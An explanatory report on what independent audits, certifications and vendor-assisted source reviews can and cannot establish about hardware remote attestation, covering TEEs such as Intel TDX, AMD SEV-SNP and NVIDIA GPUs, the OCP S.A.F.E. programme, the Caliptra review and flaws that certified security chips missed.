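# Independent audits of hardware attestation: what auditors can verify and what must still be taken on trust

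## What a device's attestation report claims, and what an auditor can test

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed information about its hardware and software so that the party can decide how far to trust it. This signed statement, called an attestation report, usually contains the device's identity, the versions of its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware), some of its settings and a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Chip makers build the signing machinery into the processor because the people who run the machine, often a cloud company, may be the people the user wants protection from. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is the part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Attestation lets an outsider learn that a TEE is in use and what it has loaded.

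A relying party is whoever bases a decision on an attestation report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, gives the examples of a bank's system that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that can keep it secret. Private AI services use the same mechanism to protect their users' prompts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) names two companies working on this. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt it has approved, and Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. Blockchain projects also rely on attestation, including BuilderNet, which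 handles millions of dollars a month according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

All these parties also rely on the chip's manufacturer, which designed the circuits, certified the signing key and often published the fingerprints that count as correct. An auditor of hardware attestation checks some of the manufacturer's claims and describes the work in an audit report. Residual trust is what the relying party must still believe without evidence after the audit.

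### From the factory to the signature

The procedure begins in the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In the first, the factory generates the key outside the chip and copies it in. Anyone who sees the key during this process can impersonate the chip, so factories protect it with measures ranging from special hardware that never exposes the key to a locked building. In the second, the chip generates the key pair itself and never releases the secret key. The factory must then protect the record of which public key came from which chip, because an attacker who altered that record could get the manufacturer to vouch for the attacker's own key.

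The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine device of a given model. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain of three keys for its server processors. A root key for the product line signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the individual chip's key. Anyone with the public root key can follow the chain down to any chip in the line.

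When the device starts, it measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from code or data so that any change to the original gives, for practical purposes, a different number. Read-only code in the device measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that, and the chain can continue up to the application. Each stage has to store its measurement where the next stage cannot alter it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so a checker has to accept it on the manufacturer's word. The IETF calls such a component a root of trust.

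To request a report, a checker sends the device a fresh random number, known as a nonce. The device adds the nonce to its measurements, signs both and sends them back. Nobody could have known the nonce beforehand, so the signature must be newer than the nonce, and an attacker cannot pass off an old report as a current one. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have taken the measurements long before it signed them, typically at start-up, and that the nonce does not show how long before.

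The device sends its measurements, version numbers, settings and a nonce, with a signature over all four. The checker tests whether the certificates lead up to the manufacturer's root, whether any have been revoked, and whether the signature fits the certified key. It also tests whether the nonce is the number it sent, whether the measurements match a reference value (the fingerprint to expect when the right code is running), and whether the version numbers and settings satisfy its policy. If the report passes, the checker accepts it. All of these tests use the report itself or data that somebody else supplied, and none involves examining the chip.

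In the IETF's RATS model, the device is the attester. The verifier checks the report and passes its result to the relying party, which makes the decision. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly, and a reference value provider, usually also the manufacturer, supplies the expected fingerprints. Chip makers commonly hold several of these roles. To trust a manufacturer, the verifier keeps the manufacturer's key in its store of trusted keys. Birkholz and colleagues mention one alternative, in which the verifier stores the keys of particular devices after "conducting a security analysis of the specific device", though few relying parties could do that analysis themselves.

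### Version numbers and how vendors retire them

A genuine chip is unsafe for secrets if its firmware has a known vulnerability, so the report uses security version numbers to show how recent the fixes are. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel, a moderator of Intel's developer forum, defines the number as a value for the "security worthiness" of one component in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security promise to hold. Intel may raise the number when an update fixes a vulnerability. The processor refuses to load microcode (the updatable code at its lowest level) with a lower number than the version it already has, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a vulnerable version.

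Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that an AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret of its own and the reported version numbers of four components. Different numbers produce a different key, which needs a different certificate, and AMD writes the numbers into that certificate. After somebody discovers a vulnerability, AMD releases new firmware and raises the minimum number. According to slides by AMD, the reported version can be no higher than the committed version, which can be no higher than the version now running. A provisional update can therefore run for a while before its number becomes visible to customers' virtual machines.

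Intel publishes data that verifiers use to identify old versions. Each round of fixes, which Intel calls a TCB recovery, defines a new level, and the verifier compares the numbers in the report with that level to get a status. Intel's *Platform TCB* lists the possible statuses, which include "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate". "ConfigurationNeeded" means that the machine has the latest fixes but needs a change in hardware settings to close a vulnerability. "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the program inside the TEE must include its own defences.

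Intel deliberately delays marking unpatched machines as out of date. According to its *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel published the data for its twenty-first recovery, which concerns virtual machines, on 10 February 2026, and those data become the default on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier that requests the default data from Intel's service can class an affected machine as UpToDate although it lacks the fixes, while a verifier that requests the "early" data will class the same machine as OutOfDate. Intel explains in its technical notes on attestation that an immediate change of status could shut out a large share of a relying party's users, whose machines have not yet been updated. Intel's own hosted verifier, Trust Authority, applies each recovery at once and lets relying parties write a grace period into their policy. The sample policy in its documentation allows seven months.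 An "UpToDate" status in a contract or audit report therefore means little unless the document also records which data the verifier used, and when.

A vendor can also revoke a single key. Chuang and colleagues had set up an automated program that issued fake reports under a genuine Intel key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that these reports would fail. According to the notice, the sample checking tool distributed with the program contains an old copy of the list and will still accept them. Intel also eventually stops servicing whole processor models. It then no longer assesses them for vulnerabilities, and from the next recovery onwards its data give them no positive result.

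### Six claims behind one signature

If every check passes, the relying party knows that a holder of a certified key recently signed a set of acceptable numbers. NVIDIA makes a much stronger claim when it describes the attestation of its graphics processors (GPUs) as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. To conclude that its data are safe on the machine, the relying party has to accept six separate claims, most of which vendors imply rather than state.

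| Claim | What must be true | How it can fail while the signature stays valid | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuineness | Only a real device of the stated model holds the signing key | Somebody copies the key in the factory or extracts it from a chip | Inspect how the vendor creates and stores keys; try to extract one |
| Coverage | The measurements include everything that shapes the device's behaviour | An unmeasured component or setting changes the outcome | Read the design; alter components and see whether the measurements change |
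| Correspondence | The vendor built the measured program from the source code that reviewers read | The vendor ships a program built from other code | Rebuild the program from source and compare |
| Enforcement | The device gives the promised protection within its threat model | A bug lets the operator read protected memory | Review the code and the design; attack the device |
| Absence of hidden functions | Nothing undocumented defeats the protection | A secret command or an added circuit opens the memory | Search the firmware and the silicon for what the documents omit |
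| Uniformity | Devices in the field are like the one that the auditor examined | The vendor, or somebody in the supply chain, sends altered devices to one customer | Examine devices drawn from the field |

The threat model in the fourth row lists the attackers and attacks that a product promises to resist, and those it does not. Genuineness, coverage and correspondence establish what is running. Enforcement and the absence of hidden functions concern how much protection it provides, and uniformity determines how far a finding about one device applies to the rest. The relying party's conclusion depends on all six, so it fails if any one of them does. An audit can disprove these properties more conclusively than it can confirm them. A single extracted key refutes genuineness for the chip it came from, and a single unmeasured file that matters refutes coverage, but an auditor who looks for such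 things and finds none has shown only that this search, with this budget, did not find any.

### One virtual machine and one GPU

Suppose a customer rents a virtual machine on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA B200 GPU to run a private language model. The processor uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to protect the whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software a cloud operator uses to run and control its customers' virtual machines. The GPU has its own confidential mode. The customer stores the model encrypted and keeps a server elsewhere that releases the decryption key only after a good attestation result.

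In the exchange Intel (2026) describes, software in the virtual machine collects one report from the processor and another, through the driver, from the GPU. Each manufacturer checks the report from its own product. Intel's Trust Authority checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's to a verification service run by NVIDIA, which compares it with the "golden measurements" that NVIDIA stores. Trust Authority then embeds NVIDIA's signed answer in a signed answer of its own, and the customer's key server acts on the result. Trust Authority can also work with a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still gets its reference values and the status of certificates from NVIDIA.

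The claim that the hardware is genuine rests on Intel's certificate for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. The customer can check both certificates and whether the maker has revoked them, but cannot see how many copies of a key exist. For certain servers with more than one processor package, Intel stores the platforms' root keys in its registration service and derives from them the public keys that it later certifies, so the claim depends on the security of Intel's servers as well as on the chip. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from Intel machines in UpToDate status and could then sign any report they liked. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. A genuine GPU report does not by itself prove that the GPU is in the server the customer is renting.

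Coverage also depends on Intel and NVIDIA, which decide what their devices measure, and the documentation has gaps. For SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs, Intel states that its data cannot be used to assess whether a program contains the software defences that certain known vulnerabilities require. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who had read the source code of the published attestation software still had to ask what one group of fingerprints referred to, in a post titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting such installations, names a validation report from the server's maker or integrator as the evidence for the server model, its BIOS and the firmware of its management controller. The form also requires that nobody can log in to the running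 workload or open a command shell in it. Such rules matter because a measurement taken at start-up cannot detect changes an administrator makes later.

Who can vouch that a software fingerprint matches particular source code depends on whose program it is. The virtual machine's own software comes from the customer or a software supplier, and a customer with the source code can build the image and register its fingerprint before any key is released. For the GPU's firmware, NVIDIA signs and hosts the reference values. A match shows that the GPU runs what NVIDIA released under that version number, but not that the release was built from source code any outsider has read. Showing that requires what evaluators call binary equivalence, which is proof that the program installed on a device was built from the reviewed source. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body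 Trusted Computing Group, says a software fingerprint "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit".

For enforcement, the customer depends on three companies. Intel promises that TDX keeps the hypervisor out, NVIDIA promises that the GPU protects data inside it, and the cloud operator promises to keep anyone who might tamper with the hardware away from the server. Intel's documentation calls GPU-only attestation an incomplete solution, because the protected virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and manages the encrypted channel to it. A failure of TDX would therefore undermine the GPU's protection as well. The operator's promise is needed because Intel and AMD both regard physical attacks like that of Chuang and colleagues as out of scope. By that definition, the extraction of Intel's keys broke no promise about enforcement, but it did break genuineness for everybody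 who accepts reports from machines in unknown hands, since anyone with an extracted key can forge reports from anywhere. Verifier software does not help here. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a verifier design built on the RATS roles, lists among its assumptions that nobody can manipulate a TEE into signing false measurements.

No document in the exchange covers hidden functions. The GPU's result includes fields for whether debugging is disabled and whether secure start-up is on, but these describe only documented functions, and the information comes from the device under suspicion. A chip with a secret debugging command or a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to the circuits, made during design or manufacture) could return the same values. The only assurance Intel and NVIDIA give against either is that they sell the products as secure. The customer also relies on the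 suppliers and factories those companies use, but has no dealings with them.

Uniformity, the claim that devices of the same kind are built alike, is the one the certificate system comes closest to taking for granted. Birkholz and colleagues explain that an endorsement lets a verifier apply one policy to all of a manufacturer's devices without knowing anything about each one. A verifier therefore treats the GPU in the customer's server and the GPU on a reviewer's bench as interchangeable. NVIDIA's result does contain a unique identifier for each GPU, which a customer can use to insist on particular devices or an auditor can use to draw a sample from a list, but nobody can tell from the identifier what circuits the GPU contains. Cloud operators add some assurance by tracking hardware through the supply chain. The Trusted Computing Group observes that customers benefit when the vendor and operator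 are separate companies, since the two would have to collude, and that this benefit shrinks as cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

### Who does the reviewing

Professional product assessors classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to the product. In a first-party review, the vendor examines its own work. In a second-party review, a customer or someone acting for a customer examines the product. In a third-party review, the reviewer neither sells nor buys the product.

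First-party reviews find real faults. In August 2026, Intel disclosed three vulnerabilities in the TDX software, in an advisory rated high in severity overall, and credited its own employees with finding them (Intel, 2026). Nobody has better access than the vendor's staff, but outsiders learn only what the vendor chooses to publish, usually after a fix exists. A vendor's failure to find a hidden function is also poor evidence that none exists, because the vendor might have put it there.

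Many of the best-known "independent" reviews of attested hardware are second-party. Google (2023) examined TDX over nine months in close collaboration with Intel's engineers, through a shared issue tracker and regular technical meetings, and Google published a further review, of TDX 1.5, in 2026. Intel does not control Google, but Google sells virtual machines protected by TDX, so it has reasons both to find flaws before attackers do and to want the product to succeed. TDX is also meant to protect Google's customers from Google itself, as the cloud operator. Intel confirmed the faults that Google reported, but customers who rely on Google's statements about what it examined and found no faults in are still trusting the operator that TDX is meant to protect them from.

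Third-party reviewers differ in who pays them and who sets the scope of the review, meaning the components, versions and kinds of attack it covers. Academic researchers such as Chuang and colleagues choose their own targets and can go outside the vendor's threat model, but they usually work without the vendor's source code. A commercial laboratory may get the source code, but under a contract with the vendor. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that a vendor undergo one vetted audit on which all cloud customers can rely, because auditing every piece of software separately is impossible. This saves work, but every customer then relies on a review with the same scope, including any exclusions the vendor and the auditor agreed on.

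## Certificates and standard laboratory evaluations

Most buyers of security hardware look for a certificate and never commission their own review. A government body issues the certificate after a commercial laboratory has examined the product. The main international standard is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), and more than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates under it. Evaluations take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong.

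### What a Common Criteria laboratory does

The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the security functions it claims for the product and defines which parts will be examined. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, which tests the product only against the security target. A national scheme then checks the laboratory's work, issues the certificate and publishes the security target with a certification report. The laboratory's own technical report, which contains the evidence for each verdict, stays confidential.

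A vendor can exclude a security function from the evaluation by assigning it to the product's environment. The laboratory then assumes the function is provided and does not test it. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, recall a version of Windows that was certified on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. The vendor of an attested processor could likewise assume that nobody hostile can touch the hardware, or that the factory keeps signing keys secret. The certificate would still be valid, but a relying party would have no evidence for either assumption.

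Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade how much evidence the vendor must supply and how closely the laboratory examines it. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the vendor added some stricter requirements to the standard set. A product with few security functions can reach a high level, because the levels measure scrutiny. The United States scheme has dropped these levels and requires every product in a category to match one published list of requirements exactly, an approach the 2022 revision of the Common Criteria also adopts.

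Much of the laboratory's work involves provoking failures. Patel describes evaluators who follow the vendor's manual to put the device into the certified configuration, then check whether it rejects forged certificates and forbidden settings. These tests catch false claims, such as a security target that lists twelve encryption options for a device that supports nine. They are weaker at finding problems that involve several requirements together, because the evaluator tests one requirement at a time. Some failures, such as a breakdown in the device's source of random numbers, cannot be caused from outside. For these, the vendor supplies a modified build, so the laboratory tests a program that differs from the one on sale.

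The search for unknown flaws is shallower than many buyers think. In evaluations against the standard lists, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tries the attacks they suggest, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Evaluations of smartcard chips often assume a much stronger attacker. In both cases, the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time, and a vendor can take its next product to a less thorough laboratory. Patel cites a certified terminal for entering bank PINs that researchers defeated using a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

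A certificate applies to one version of the product in one configuration. This can conflict with attestation, because a relying party that insists on the latest fixes may accept only firmware newer than the version the laboratory tested. Schemes let vendors extend a certificate to minor updates, but Patel notes that this takes longer than releasing the patch. In the meantime, an operator may have to choose between the certified version and the patched one.

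### Validating the cryptography

FIPS 140-3 is the United States standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that generates keys, encrypts and signs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with the Canadian government. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module at one of four levels. The higher levels include resistance to physical tampering. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to its historical list.

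For an attested device, a validation matters mainly because of the signing key. If the chip's random numbers are predictable, an outsider may be able to work out the key and forge reports. Laboratories therefore ask for raw output from the physical source of randomness, but Patel reports that this source is often in circuitry licensed from another company, which will not document it. NIST also validates individual algorithms, and the usual problem is that the validation doesn't match the product. It may cover the right code library on a different processor, or a version older than the one in the product. Validation has also missed serious faults. Janovsky and colleagues cite researchers who found badly flawed random number generators just by reading the documents that vendors publish for FIPS 140.

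### S.A.F.E.: one firmware review for many customers

The Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E., is a working example of the Trusted Computing Group's idea of a single audit for all cloud customers. Microsoft and Google set it up in 2023 with the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for data-centre hardware. In a post for Microsoft, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Bryankel (2023) explains that cloud companies had each been paying for their own audits of suppliers' firmware and that nobody else saw the results. Under S.A.F.E., the device vendor commissions one review and can show it to everyone.

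The manufacturer picks the reviewer from a list of OCP-approved companies. Bryankel argues that the programme, combined with attestation, removes the need to trust a single entity, because the reviewer is independent of both the manufacturer and the cloud operator. The reviewer also has its own reputation to protect. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer and decides whether to disclose the review, so the reviewer's independence is limited in the same way as under the Common Criteria.

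A review begins with the reviewer checking the vendor's threat model, or writing one if none exists, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the security firm NCC Group. The vendor provides internal design documents and circuit schematics for this work and makes its engineers available. The reviewer also compares the threat model with OCP's list of common threats, which makes it harder for a vendor to leave out an inconvenient attack. The threat model helps determine which of three scopes the review will have.

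Scope 1 covers attacks on the firmware from outside the device. The reviewer reads the source code, including the code for updates, debugging, keys and attestation. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components inside the device. *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page by IOActive, which sells these reviews, places TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV in Scope 2, along with attestation across those boundaries. It also adds the hardware design code to the material under review. Kondziela and colleagues found unclear boundaries in one device between the main system and a new TEE that would have let one attack the other.

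Only Scope 3 covers physical attack. The reviewer tries to make the chip misbehave with electrical, electromagnetic or optical disturbances, and looks for secrets leaking through its power use or emissions. NCC Group recently injected faults into a device's main chip to get around its check on start-up firmware, and showed within a short time that such attacks were plausible. A vendor can use different scopes within one product, such as Scope 3 for a processor's root of trust and Scope 2 for its main cores. A relying party worried about key extraction of the kind Chuang and colleagues carried out should therefore check which parts of the chip were reviewed at Scope 3.

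The reviewer gives the vendor a confidential report with every finding, and the vendor chooses which ones to fix. After a retest, the vendor can ask for a short-form report, a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the device, gives a hash of the firmware and scores each remaining finding. It leaves out details such as function names. The reviewer can refuse to issue one if the vendor withheld information that the review needed. Otherwise, the vendor decides whether and when to publish. The published reports therefore skew favourable, and the absence of a report could mean a bad result, an unfinished repair or no review at all.

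The short-form report is more useful for attestation than an ordinary certificate because it includes a hash. A verifier could compare the hash with the firmware measurement in a device's attestation report to learn whether a reviewer had looked at that exact version. Intel planned a live demonstration of this at OCP's summit in October 2023. But the hash alone does not establish correspondence.

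For a new release, the vendor supplies the changes since the last reviewed version, and the reviewer examines them and checks whether they affect the rest of the code. IOActive expects this to take 75–90% less code-review effort than a first review. Since October 2025, Microsoft has required companies that want it to sign their start-up firmware to get a review of at least Scope 1 every twelve months, or sooner after a vulnerability or a major change. When the programme began, Alex Matrosov, head of the firmware-security company Binarly, told Dark Reading, in *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*, that manual code review was too slow and costly to make much difference without automation. OCP will make AI-assisted review compulsory from 1 January 2027.

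A S.A.F.E. review does not give a product a pass or fail result. Kondziela and colleagues state that the only assurance it offers is "that a review was performed with a common, standardized approach". This is less than the "reasonable" or even "limited" assurance an accountant gives, because the reviewer expresses no overall opinion of the product. A device with serious open findings can have a published report and OCP's endorsement, so a reader has to read the report to learn about those findings.

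OCP partly filled this gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of minimum requirements for each type of device that gives reviewers something definite to test. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting a review service by the test company Keysight, lists some of them. The root of trust must measure the firmware, make the measurements available for attestation, and have defences against fault injection, and the device must refuse to return to older firmware. Vendors declare whether they comply, and Tetrel, another reviewer, says on its page *Open Compute Project* that it checks these declarations during S.A.F.E. reviews. Missing a requirement does not automatically disqualify a device, but the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway.

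### The Caliptra review

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, which publishes both the circuit design and the firmware. Caliptra holds the chip's identity and measures its firmware, so a flaw in it could undermine every attestation report from the chip. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review it in August and September 2023 under the S.A.F.E. rules. The full report is public, which is unusual.

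*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) covers three components: the read-only start-up code, the first updatable code that it loads, and the firmware that runs afterwards. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review, with two colleagues in support. The hardware design was formally out of scope, although they consulted it and briefly checked the circuits for verifying signatures. They worked from an outdated specification because the current draft was private to members of the Trusted Computing Group. The firmware is in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors except in blocks that programmers mark as unsafe. Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many to review in the time, so the consultants concentrated on those an attacker could reach.

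They reported 26 findings, of which two were high risk, five medium, six low and thirteen informational. One high-risk flaw was in the read-only code. Before running new firmware, this code computes the firmware's hash with a circuit that other parts of the chip can also use, and checks the signature against the result. A lock should have kept the other parts out during the calculation, but the code did not take the lock and confirm that it held it in a single step. A malicious component could therefore interfere, so that Caliptra verified a clean program and then ran a malicious one. Chip makers cannot patch read-only code after manufacture, so a review before production is especially valuable.

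The other high-risk flaw affected how attestation reports are signed. Caliptra derives separate keys for different pieces of software on the chip and arranges their measurements in a tree. A command that added a new branch could change the keys of existing branches. A device might then send a certificate for one key and a signature made with another.

Two of the wider criticisms matter just as much to a relying party. At that time Caliptra could not load its own firmware and relied on another component on the chip to do it. Kisliakov and colleagues pointed out that the chain of measurements therefore began with that component, which Caliptra could not measure. They also found that Caliptra's defences against fault injection covered only some of the functions that needed them. They recommended hardware sensors, because an attacker who has the chip can keep trying until a software defence fails.

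NCC Group retested the code in October, found one more problem, and reported that the developers had correctly fixed everything by 13 October. However, the table of findings lists one informational finding, about identifiers that Caliptra fails to change after an error, as "Risk Accepted", meaning that the developers did not fix it. The discrepancy is harmless, but only a reader with the full report could notice it.

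The review shows that a month of skilled work can find and remove serious flaws at the root of an attestation system. Its findings apply to particular versions of published code. A chip maker who adopts Caliptra has to connect it to the rest of the processor and may make mistakes, so OCP's reviewers offer separate audits of products whose makers want to use the Caliptra name.

### Flaws that evaluators missed

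Three discoveries in certified security chips show what evaluations can miss. In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a fault in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated RSA keys. It let an attacker calculate some private keys from the public ones. The chips held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ or higher, and two of the certificates that Janovsky and colleagues trace date from 2012. More than a hundred other certificates refer to those two. The fault had been in certified products for at least five years, during which laboratories repeatedly evaluated cards and other devices built on the chips.

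Infineon answered that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the whole code library and that the evaluations had revealed no mathematical weakness. This defence is awkward because Infineon was conceding that the evaluations could not detect one. It was also hard to tell from the certificates who was at risk. In June 2017, authorities across the EU received a memo that named two affected products, but Estonia's government learned only in September that its identity cards were vulnerable. Even a search through the references between certificates would have missed the Estonian card, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty library.

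TPM-FAIL, published in November 2019, described a timing flaw in some trusted platform modules (TPMs), the components that store keys and sign measurements in many computers. A TPM generates a new secret random number for each signature, and the affected TPMs signed faster when that number was small. An attacker who timed enough signatures could pick out the fast ones and calculate the signing key from them. An affected STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, and Intel's affected firmware TPM had a FIPS 140-2 validation. Certified TPMs were required to resist timing attacks, so the laboratory that evaluated the STMicroelectronics chip had to look for this kind of leak, but it did not find it.

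EUCLEAK is the most striking of the three. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French laboratory NinjaLab showed that Infineon's code for another type of signature leaked the secret key through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. By Roche's account, the fault went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. An attacker needs physical access and specialist equipment to clone a device. NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack in late 2024, as Kondziela (2025) describes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

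The eighty evaluations probably involved far fewer than eighty independent searches for flaws. When a laboratory evaluates a card or a TPM built on a certified chip, it normally relies on the chip's earlier results and concentrates on what is new. This avoids repeating expensive work, but an oversight in the first evaluation carries over into the later ones. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) examined the references among 5,394 certificates and identified about a dozen components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely.

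The scheme did respond to EUCLEAK: some products with BSI certificates needed recertification because they met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Patel points out that no certificate promises freedom from flaws, and that new discoveries will defeat any analysis with a fixed budget. This is a fair defense of certification in the case of ROCA, which required new mathematics. It is weaker for the other two, since evaluators had known for many years that secret keys can leak through timing and emissions.

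### Certified products as a population

To measure how common vulnerabilities are in certified products, beyond the famous failures, Janovsky and colleagues (2023) matched all 5,356 Common Criteria certificates then on record, active and archived, with the main US vulnerability database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of the products, about 7%. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before certification, so the laboratories could in principle have found them by searching. The rest became public afterward. The matching program relied on product names, so about one match in ten was wrong and it probably missed many others.

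Products at higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average, but not noticeably fewer of them. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, where −1 would mean that severity always fell as the level rose. Stricter vulnerability analysis was similarly associated with lower severity, at −0.34. Both correlations are moderate and may partly reflect the kinds of product that seek high levels. The study had no matched group of uncertified products, so it cannot show how much safer certification makes a product.

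The figures are of very little use for the chips that matter most to attestation. Makers of smartcards and similar chips seldom report flaws to the public database. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the whole category, one of them ROCA, so they left smartcards out of their statistics. A secure chip with no publicly recorded vulnerabilities may still have flaws that its maker has not reported.

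The researchers also read 25 certificate updates that vendors had made after a vulnerability appeared. In one, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to ensure it stayed switched off. In several others, vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the certified boundary and gave their reasons in a document that the public cannot see. The European Union has since tightened the rules. Its own Common Criteria scheme, which began issuing certificates in 2025, requires vendors to monitor certified products for vulnerabilities and analyse the effect of any they find.

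### What a certificate contributes to the six claims

| Claim | Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3 certificate | Published S.A.F.E. report |
|---|---|---|
| Genuineness | Some support, if the scope includes how the device creates and stores its keys | Some support, mainly at Scope 3 |
| Coverage | Support only if the security target lists measurement as a function | Good support if the reviewer read the code that takes the measurements |
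| Correspondence | Weak: the vendor must identify the version that the laboratory tested | Partial: the report contains the firmware's hash |
| Enforcement | The main subject, for one version and a stated strength of attacker | The main subject, within the chosen scope |
| Absence of hidden functions | Little support | Some support for source code and, from Scope 2, the circuit design, but none for the finished chip |
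| Uniformity | None | None |

Certificates and standard laboratory evaluations give their strongest evidence on enforcement, but a reader still needs to know what each one covered. On correspondence, Patel reports that vendors often cannot connect the version number they give to the firmware they delivered for testing. On uniformity, the laboratory has only the samples that the vendor chose to send, and an altered device would have the same model number and certificate as the rest.

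## Source-code reviews carried out with the vendor's help

Some of the most detailed published reviews of attested processors come from cloud companies that sell protected virtual machines. The chip maker shares its source code with the cloud company's engineers and answers their questions. These engineers can investigate anything that looks suspicious in the code they receive, whereas a certification laboratory tests the claims in a security target.

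Google first reviewed SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting a virtual machine from its host. That review began in 2021, according to the slides *Securing the Unseen*, and Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues published the results in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (2022). Google then reviewed version 1.0 of Intel's TDX before it went on sale, and Aktas, Cohen and colleagues published *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* in 2023. Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5, as Hania, Villard and colleagues describe in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (2024). Google also reviewed version 1.5 in 2025, and Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* in February 2026.

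All three TDX reviews focus on the TDX module, which runs protected virtual machines at the host's request, and on the loaders that install it. The reviewers left out MCHECK, which checks the platform's configuration before TDX starts, and the quoting enclave, a small SGX program that signs the attestation reports. In the table, the number of AMD issues comes from Forshaw (2022), and the number of lesser items in 2026 comes from Intel's account of the work, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026).

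| | SEV-SNP | TDX 1.0 | TDX 1.5, first review | TDX 1.5, second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Google (Cohen and colleagues) | Google (Aktas and colleagues) | Microsoft and Intel (Hania and colleagues) | Google (Swidowski and colleagues) |
| Effort | Several months | Nine months | Four months, ending with two weeks together on site | Five months |
| Access | Source code and production chips | Pre-release source code and design documents, but no test machine | Source code and design documents, with an emulator as the main test system | Source code, documents and a machine running TDX |
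| Methods | Code reading, automated malformed inputs, cryptographic tests, attacks from a plug-in card | Code and design reading, code-analysis tools | Code and design reading, tests in the emulator | Code reading, live tests, code-analysis tools, AI |
| Findings | 19 issues | 10 vulnerabilities from 81 possible attack routes, and 5 hardening changes | 6 vulnerabilities from 29 possible attack routes, and 15 recommendations | 5 vulnerabilities and 35 lesser items |
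| Main exclusions | Physical attacks on the processor and memory | Source of MCHECK and other microcode, hardware design, quoting enclave, malicious hardware | MCHECK, quoting enclave | Source of MCHECK, quoting enclave, leaks through a virtual machine's memory-access patterns |

### How access shaped the findings

Google's engineers had real AMD chips, so they could test how the firmware behaved next to hostile hardware. They programmed a card plugged into a server to act as a malicious peripheral, and AMD's firmware accepted addresses controlled by the card as if they were ordinary memory. A malicious host could use this to give the firmware false settings for a customer's virtual machine and turn on its debug mode, which lets the host have the machine's memory decrypted. The team also ran Wycheproof, a set of edge-case tests for cryptographic code, and found a memory error in a signature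 check. Another flaw let them recover part of a secret key that identifies the platform, so the review was relevant to whether a platform is genuine as well as whether it enforces its protections.

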